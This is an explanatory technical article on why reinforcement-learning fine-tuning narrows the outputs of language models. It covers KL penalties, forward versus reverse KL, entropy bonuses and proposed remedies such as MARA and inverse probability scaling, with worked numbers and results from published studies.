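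The change in how a model solves problems helps explain its loss of coverage. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) trained models using PPO with a KL penalty and sorted their responses by strategy, such as checking each step or only the final result. Before training, a model solving number puzzles mainly used three strategies. Afterwards it mostly used the one with the highest success rate. They measured each strategy's success rate by giving the models the opening of a response that followed it. On the puzzles, these rates barely changed with training, so most of the improvement came from choosing the better strategy more often.

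This is what the bandit model predicts if each strategy is an arm, and it happened even with a KL penalty. It also suggests why pass@k can fall. The strategy with the best average success rate may still fail on problems that a less successful strategy would solve, and training shifts probability away from the less successful strategy on every prompt that looks similar.

### A recommender that ranks better but finds less

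Researchers can rarely count exactly how many alternatives a language model has lost, because they can't list every possible response, but they can in product recommendation. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to predict a shopper's next purchase by writing a three-part product code. The catalogs held between 3,459 and 18,357 products, so they could compute the probability of every product for every test user.

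They first trained the model on recorded purchases, then ran GRPO for about 1,700 steps with groups of 16 and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the actual next purchase appeared among the model's top 5, 10, 100 or 500 products, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | +0.71 | +0.44 | −2.77 | −5.14 |
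| Industrial | +0.54 | +0.51 | −1.27 | −1.51 |
| Beauty | +0.28 | +0.47 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| Toys | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Sports | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

A shop that displays ten products would mostly see an improvement, but one that passes several hundred candidates to a second ranking system would lose some of the right products. The loss is large only on Office. On Beauty, Toys and Sports, where the researchers used settings developed for the other two datasets, recall fell by less than a percentage point.

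The policy also became much more concentrated. On Office, its entropy over products fell from 6.0 to 3.1, equivalent to going from about 400 equally likely products to about 22. But Chen and colleagues point out that concentration can't explain the loss of recall, because recall here depends only on the order of the products, and making likely products likelier and unlikely ones less likely doesn't change that order.

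pass@k behaves differently because it depends on random samples. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. If training sharpens this to 98.3% and 1.7%, pass@10 drops from 99.4% to 16%, yet the right answer is still second in the ranking. A fall in pass@k can therefore come from concentration alone, while the recommender must have moved some good products below worse ones.

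Chen and colleagues attribute this reordering to negative advantages. The data record only one next purchase per shopper. When that product is among the 16 samples, GRPO rewards it and penalizes the other 15, even though similar shoppers went on to buy many of them. The network shares its weights across shoppers, so these penalties also lower the products' scores for shoppers who would have bought them. When the right product isn't among the 16, every reward is zero and the policy-gradient term can't raise that product's score again. At the start of training, this happened for 58% to 89% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

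With separate logits for each shopper, none of this would happen, because an update would leave the order of all the unsampled products intact.

The experiments support this explanation. When the researchers kept only the positive advantages, both the loss in the top 500 and the gain at the top disappeared. When they kept only the negative ones, the right product dropped out of the top 500 for another 19% to 21% of test users. They also predicted which users would be affected by adding up, before any reinforcement learning, the rewards and penalties that each product would receive from the starting model's top candidates. In a later run on Office, recall fell by 27.4 percentage points for the group whose next purchase had the most negative total, and rose by about 3 points for users whose next purchase had a positive total.

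The same damage can occur without policy gradients. Chen and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs and needs no sampling during training. Recall in the top 500 on Office fell by 4.1 points when the rejected product was one of the model's own top candidates, but didn't fall when it was a random product.

This problem affects a reward that checks mathematical answers less, because a response marked wrong usually is wrong. Requests that have many good answers but only one recorded choice are more like the shopping data.

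### Sameness from other causes

Finished models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, but reinforcement learning is not always the cause. In 2022 users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 favored certain numbers when asked for a random one between 0 and 100. Its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, and had a probability between 10% and 70%. The base model davinci spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with a slight preference for 42. Many people attributed the difference to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers had given the top rating.

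Imitating only top-rated samples resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for those samples and 0 for the rest, so the two methods can narrow a model for related reasons. Imitation can also narrow a model when people don't select the samples, as happened with the translation system trained to imitate its own output.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story. They used five versions of the request, each 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. More than half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

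If each model's own sampling noise had determined which names and places it used most, models from four organizations would probably have ended up with different ones. The overlap suggests a common cause, such as similar training data or similar preferences among the people and models that judged their outputs.

The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, which let Hamilton and Mimno search for the source. The 11 words were rare in novels and in the web text used for pretraining. They were also uncommon in the stories used after pretraining, but less so in the later stages:

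| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Frequency in the data alone can't explain how 3% to 11% became 88.3%. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the other stories contain, and so toward the few harmless ones. They leave this guess for later work.

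The comparison also exaggerates the amplification, because much of the training set is fan fiction and other stories on particular subjects, while the test prompts left the subject open. Lighthouses could be much more common among training stories written for equally open requests. Because the study compares finished models, it can't separate the effect of policy gradients from that of DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Sampling responses to the same prompts from OLMo's checkpoints after each stage would help separate them.

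The sameness extends beyond wording to plot. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared the plots of stories by ten models with those of stories people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human readers and automatic methods. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, made little difference, and neither did telling the models what to avoid.

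Raising the sampling temperature is a weak remedy once one choice dominates. If a model sets its story in a lighthouse with 99% probability and somewhere else with 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the alternative's probability only to 3.6%. The higher temperature also flattens the distribution for every other token choice in the story, so the wording becomes erratic long before the locations become varied.

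## What a KL penalty changes, and other ways to stop the concentration

Without a penalty, widening the logit gap between the best output and the rest always raises the expected reward, so training has no finite stopping point. A KL penalty puts a price on each further widening. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise becomes

J_β = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ref).

### The best policy with a penalty

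To find the maximum, define a new distribution G by multiplying each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

G(y) = ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( G(y)/ref(y) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

J_β = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G).

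*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity. Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy and the divergence is zero only when π equals G, the best policy is G.

For two outputs, the logit gap under G is the reference model's gap plus Δ/β, where Δ is the difference in reward. With a 50/50 reference and Δ = 0.1:

| β | Final logit gap | Final probability of the better output |
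|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100% minus about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% |

The penalty rules out complete collapse for any β above zero, but at β = 0.001 nobody could tell the difference.

A KL penalty strong enough to preserve variety on easy prompts can prevent learning on hard ones. Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference model writes a correct response once in a million attempts. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty succeeds only 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

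Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and G as the posterior. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the reference model, and a classifier gives one a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other a 30% chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.1, the odds become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, as if ten independent classifiers had given the same probabilities. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the solution better than it justifies the small values of β that developers use. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing β.

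It separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if the requirement is pass-or-fail, a developer could sample from the reference model and discard every text that fails. This keeps the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts and requires no training.

### How the penalty changes the update

REINFORCE can handle the penalty by replacing the reward with

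r(y) − β log( π(y)/ref(y) ).

The more an output's probability exceeds its reference value, the more the penalty takes off its reward. An output that has become rarer than in the reference model gets a bonus. For two outputs with a 50/50 reference, the logit gap g then grows under exact gradients at the rate

2p(1 − p)(Δ − βg).

The gap g starts at zero, where the penalty has no effect. It stops growing at g = Δ/β, and if sampling noise pushes it past that point, the average update brings it back.

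This can take a long time, because near a corner the factor p(1 − p) weakens the effect of the penalty as much as that of the reward. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the better output reaches 99% after about 850 units of training time, compared with 541 without a penalty. It then takes on the order of a million units to settle at its final value. A run that stops after 1,000 units would look much the same with or without the penalty.

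### When outputs tie

If two outputs have the same reward, their exponential factors in G are equal, so for any β the best policy keeps the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the earlier example with A at 30%, B at 20% and a wrong output C at 50%, a small β gives a final policy of about 60% A and 40% B.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the target for pass-or-fail rewards approaches the reference model with all wrong responses filtered out, so it keeps all the variety among correct responses. But the reward also increasingly dominates the gradient, and at β = 0 the gradient is plain REINFORCE, which has no term to preserve that variety.

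The tied-output example shows that the reward's effect can be much larger than the penalty's. Without a penalty, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 1.5 to 3 in 20 units of time. The reward is then raising the logarithm of that ratio by about 0.018 per unit, while a penalty with β = 0.001 would lower it by about 0.00031. The penalty's effect becomes the larger one only after C has almost disappeared, and restoring the original ratio then takes thousands of units. A training run can therefore lose most of B's probability even though the best policy gives B 40%.

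### The direction of the divergence

The penalty described so far, KL(π ‖ ref), is called the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs instead. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive its solution:

β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This form assumes that the reference model can produce an output with the highest reward.) With Δ = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, the better output ends at 71% for β = 0.1, 95% for β = 0.01 and 99.5% for β = 0.001. Reducing β tenfold therefore makes the worse output about ten times rarer, instead of wiping it out.

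The difference matters because GRPO may apply the forward penalty by accident, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which describes a KL penalty as part of the standard GRPO update, gives the usual estimate for each token as

ref/π − log(ref/π) − 1.

The average of this estimate over the policy's own samples equals the reverse KL. But if the software differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed, the average gradient is the gradient of the forward KL. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logit of output a is then β(π(a) − ref(a)), which doesn't vanish as the policy approaches a single deterministic output.

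GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged, which weakens the penalty relative to the rewards when the rewards are close together. In an example with β = 0.04, large groups and a 50/50 reference, two outputs have rewards that differ by 0.1. With the forward penalty, the worse output keeps 16% of the probability without the division and only about 0.04% with it. The effect of a given β can therefore depend heavily on whether a program divides the advantages.

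More variety doesn't always help, however. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got better results in mathematics with reverse KL. The paper suggests this is because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task required.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds τH(π) to the expected reward, where τ sets its strength. The best policy is then

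π(y) ∝ exp( r(y)/τ ),

a softmax of the rewards. This is the KL solution with a reference model that makes every output equally likely. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a term that rewards outputs the reference model finds likely.

The bonus has the same exponential sensitivity to reward differences as the KL penalty. Unlike the penalty, it makes tied outputs equally likely regardless of their starting probabilities, so the 30/20/50 policy would go to about 50% A and 50% B.

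This indifference to the starting point is a problem for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If a million of these texts received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, the best policy would produce a rewarded text at least half the time only if τ were below about 0.0009. With a KL penalty, the reference model already assigns very little probability to most of the gibberish.

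### The penalty as a limit on step length

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* calls the penalised objective the standard trust-region formulation, meaning that it keeps each update within a region where the learner's data is reliable. Some researchers think this is the penalty's main purpose and that any variety it preserves is a side effect.

If the reference moves with the policy, a KL penalty slows the concentration but doesn't limit it. Suppose training fully solves the penalised problem, makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again. Each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. With a reward gap of Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a 50/50 policy gives the better output 73% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 99.995% after ten. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.01.

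A limit on step length can still be useful. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, with β = 0.04. On tasks with a sparse reward at the end, removing the penalty made the error rise during training instead of fall. *Target Policy Optimization* trained these models from scratch and reused each batch several times, so the penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its data. This kind of collapse is a failure to learn, which is different from concentration on a good output.

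### Is KL-regularised training "designed to mode collapse"?

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the usual penalised objective often has a concentrated solution, so that training correctly will remove variety. They define a solution as multimodal, meaning that it has several peaks, if every high-reward output has a high probability. An objective fails this test under either of two conditions:

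- Rewards differ and β is small, so that the exponential turns slight differences in reward into enormous differences in probability.
- Rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favors some of the correct outputs. The best policy then keeps the imbalance, whatever the value of β.

Both follow from the formula for G. But the second condition describes a failure to add variety that the reference model never had, which isn't what most people mean by collapse. A policy that starts with two correct answers whose probabilities are in a ratio of 15 to 1, and ends with the same ratio, hasn't lost any variety among its correct answers.

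When one output has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, two groups of outputs earned rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model made the first group's outputs about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts that the favored group should switch at β = 0.132. The trained policy favored the first group at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

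Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), cancels the reference model's preference among good outputs. From the samples whose reward is above a threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest, called the anchor z. Every other good sample y then gets the reward

r(z) + β( log ref(z) − log ref(y) ).

In the solution, all outputs above the threshold have the same probability. If β is 0.01 and the reference model makes the anchor ten times as likely as another correct output, the less likely output gets an extra 0.023 reward. This bonus also provides a signal when every sample in a group is correct, which the ordinary reward does not.

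They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by asking for a random integer that is either 1 or 2 and rewarding both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, across several values of β, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

This experiment is good evidence for the remedy, but its results don't fit the diagnosis. The penalised objective keeps the base model's ratio between tied answers, so it can't explain why a policy that began by giving both answers came to give only one, and still less why some runs settled on 2. The dynamics described in earlier sections explain the results better, since sampling noise and the initial advantage of likely outputs can shift the ratio much faster than a small penalty restores it.

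In a second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model. The table shows the score from a different reward model, the number of functionally distinct responses and the diversity in meaning on new prompts:

| Training | Score | Distinct responses | Diversity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
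| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with the forward KL did best on the first two measures, but none of the trained models regained the original diversity in meaning. The standard errors for distinct responses are about 0.25, so the lead of MARA with the reverse KL over GRPO could easily be due to chance.

### Training recipes that drop the penalty

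Several published recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, for different reasons. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF is meant to keep the model close to it. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, reports that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, so the penalty doesn't justify the computing resources needed to run a second copy of the model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted it because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of the two H100 processors available.

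If a policy moves far despite the penalty, the chosen β was too small to keep it close to the reference policy. This doesn't mean that a penalty is useless, but removing one that weak gives up little protection for variety.

Asymmetric clipping is the main replacement for the KL penalty. DAPO raises the limit on increases in a token's probability and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged, which *KTAE* (2025) describes as a measure against entropy collapse. *BFS-PO* (2026) uses the same limits, 28% for increases and 20% for decreases, and *Aryabhata 2* also clips asymmetrically. Magistral's developers say the usual upper limit holds back rare but important reasoning steps. Jin and colleagues' experiments showed that raising only the upper limit can increase entropy during training. But clipping limits the change per batch and doesn't give the objective a finite stopping point, so it can't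 guarantee any particular amount of variety at the end of training.

DAPO and Magistral also discard groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong. The advantages in these groups are all zero, so discarding them makes better use of each batch but doesn't stop the policy from concentrating on one of several equally rewarded answers.

To control entropy directly, Petrenko and colleagues propose REPO, a family of methods that modify the advantages, and ADAPO, which adjusts the asymmetric clipping limits during training. They report that the resulting models keep producing varied outputs, perform better and remain easier to train on new tasks. These methods act on total entropy, which can stay high even when the model always uses the same approach, because the wording still varies.

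Some evidence also favors keeping the penalty. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, removing the penalty improved results on reasoning tasks at most training steps, but the model trained with it consistently did better on general benchmarks. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) kept a KL term, updated the reference model repeatedly and beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems. Their method also changed the clipping and the correction for reused samples, so the improvement may not come from the penalty.

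Another option is to change the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL for preserving pass@k. Kruszewski and colleagues use the filtered reference model as an explicit target p and multiply each update by a factor that depends on (p/π)^(1 − α). When α is close to 1, the method is nearly REINFORCE. When α is 0, it minimises the forward KL to the target, and a correct output gets a larger update the further its probability is below its target probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write machine-checked proofs and tested it on 200 unseen problems. Low values of α gave the best coverage with 256 attempts of any method they tested, while higher values reduced coverage but improved accuracy on a single attempt.

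### Moving each logit by a fixed total

If collapse happens because the same reward can raise a logit again and again, a rule that limits the total should prevent it. In 2023 two researchers proposed such a rule, called action-conditioned TD error. It replaces the policy's average reward in the advantage with q(a), a running estimate of the reward for the sampled action itself. After each sample of a with reward R,

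θ(a) ← θ(a) + η( R − q(a) )

q(a) ← q(a) + α( R − q(a) ).

Both updates are proportional to the same prediction error, so the total change in the logit is always η/α times the total change in the estimate. Once q(a) has risen from 0 to the action's true reward r(a), the logit has risen by ηr(a)/α and stops changing. How often the policy samples the action affects only how soon this happens.

Suppose a model can finish a sentence with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5. With η = α = 1 and a 50/50 start, it ends up choosing "wedding" 62% of the time and "party" 38%. In general, the final policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(ηr/α) and normalised, which is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with β = α/η. In the bandit, the rule therefore reaches this optimum without a reference model or a penalty.

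Finite logits don't guarantee variety, though. If one action earns a reward of 100 and another earns 10, the same settings multiply the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's by e⁹⁰.

The researchers tried the rule on a very small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. When trained with PPO, the model immediately settled on alternating between cooperation and defection. As the theory predicts, the model trained with the new rule didn't settle on a fixed strategy, but the outcome varied across ten trials. Average behavior changed very slowly, perhaps toward a softmax of the returns or toward choosing at random. A trial with different payoffs suggested it was moving toward random choice, which would mean the model was failing to learn from the reward.

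The results also depended on implementation details, such as whether the program whitened the advantages (rescaled each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Whitening would defeat the purpose of the rule, because it enlarges the errors again as they approach zero. The researchers planned a test on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models couldn't learn the game. The experiment supports the mechanism in the bandit but provides little evidence about language models.

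### Dividing the reward by the output's probability

Sinha and colleagues change a different part of the update. The ordinary gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so they divide the reward by that probability. With exact gradients, this inverse probability scaling gives

dθ(a)/dt = r(a) − π(a) Σ r(b),

with the sum over all outputs. The logits stop moving when each output's probability is proportional to its reward. If A and B tie, the more likely one loses ground until they are equal.

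This equation is also the gradient for supervised training on outputs sampled in proportion to their rewards, so the method is a form of distribution matching, as is Kruszewski and colleagues' method when α = 0.

The new target can leave most of the probability on bad outputs when there are many of them. If two good outputs earn a reward of 1 and 1,000 bad ones earn 0.01 each, the two good ones together get only 17% of the probability. Spreading probability is harmless when all the outputs are good, as when two good outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end at 53% and 47%. The target also requires non-negative rewards, and adding a constant to all of them changes the solution, so it suits pass-or-fail rewards better than scores from a reward model.

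Sinha and colleagues' version of GRPO estimates an output's probability by its share of the group. The earlier group of eight samples had A five times, B twice and the wrong output C once. The scaled rewards are 1.6 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, and their average over the eight samples is 2. Each sample of A therefore has a negative advantage, although A is correct, and each sample of B has a positive one. Ordinary GRPO would have favored A over B.

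The method works only if a program can recognise when two responses are the same. If all eight responses are worded differently and each counts as a separate output, every share is 1/8 and the scaling has no effect. Grouping responses by final answer doesn't help with a mathematics problem that has one correct answer, because all the correct solutions then count as the same output.

HypoSpace, a benchmark whose puzzles have several valid answers, avoids this difficulty because a program can list them all. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on three kinds of puzzle, using a KL penalty for every method, and measured the share of valid answers that appeared among the model's samples:

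| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| With inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These differences are large and averaged over five random seeds, but the size of the gain is less certain. On the causal graphs, all 15 tested combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probability beat GRPO's 16%, but their results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the main result uses the best one.

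Their results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret. They compared their method with REINVENT, an established algorithm, by counting the different high-scoring molecules each found. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, which restricts the chemical reactions used to make a molecule, REINVENT found about one molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and score threshold, and it found 5,433 molecules in all, the first 100 within about 1,430 evaluations. The set-ups may differ, but REINVENT's near-total failure in the first study probably reflects that study's settings rather than the algorithm.

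### Does collapse happen whatever the regularisation?

Sinha and colleagues' theorem describes gradient ascent on expected reward alone, so it doesn't support the claim in their abstract that collapse is inevitable "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm". They state that the theorem holds with an entropy bonus or KL penalty "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding either one changes the objective.

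With a KL penalty, the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities converges to a finite value. For a reward gap of 0.1, a 50/50 reference and β = 0.1, the better output's probability settles at 73%, however long exact-gradient training continues. If two outputs have equal reward, a KL penalty returns their probabilities to the reference ratio, while an entropy bonus makes them equal. The paper's own method is another counterexample to the claim about algorithms, unless it also counts as a change of objective.

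One of their experiments shows that their entropy bonus failed to prevent the concentration, but it doesn't support the broader claim that no bonus could. A policy moves through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, A with 35 possible paths and B with 7. GRPO with the entropy bonus ended with nearly all its samples at A. With a bonus for the entropy of whole paths, the optimal policy would make all 42 paths equally likely, which puts 83% of samples at A and 17% at B. Their bonus was therefore too weak, too local or too slow to hold the policy at that split.

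A policy trained with a KL penalty can still become nearly deterministic. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalised solution gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse to a deterministic distribution. This is mathematically correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also nonzero. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues make the more defensible claim that regularisation opposes collapse and softens it. In the runs on HypoSpace and on the numbers 1 and 2, models with a KL penalty still missed most of the valid answers or gave only one.
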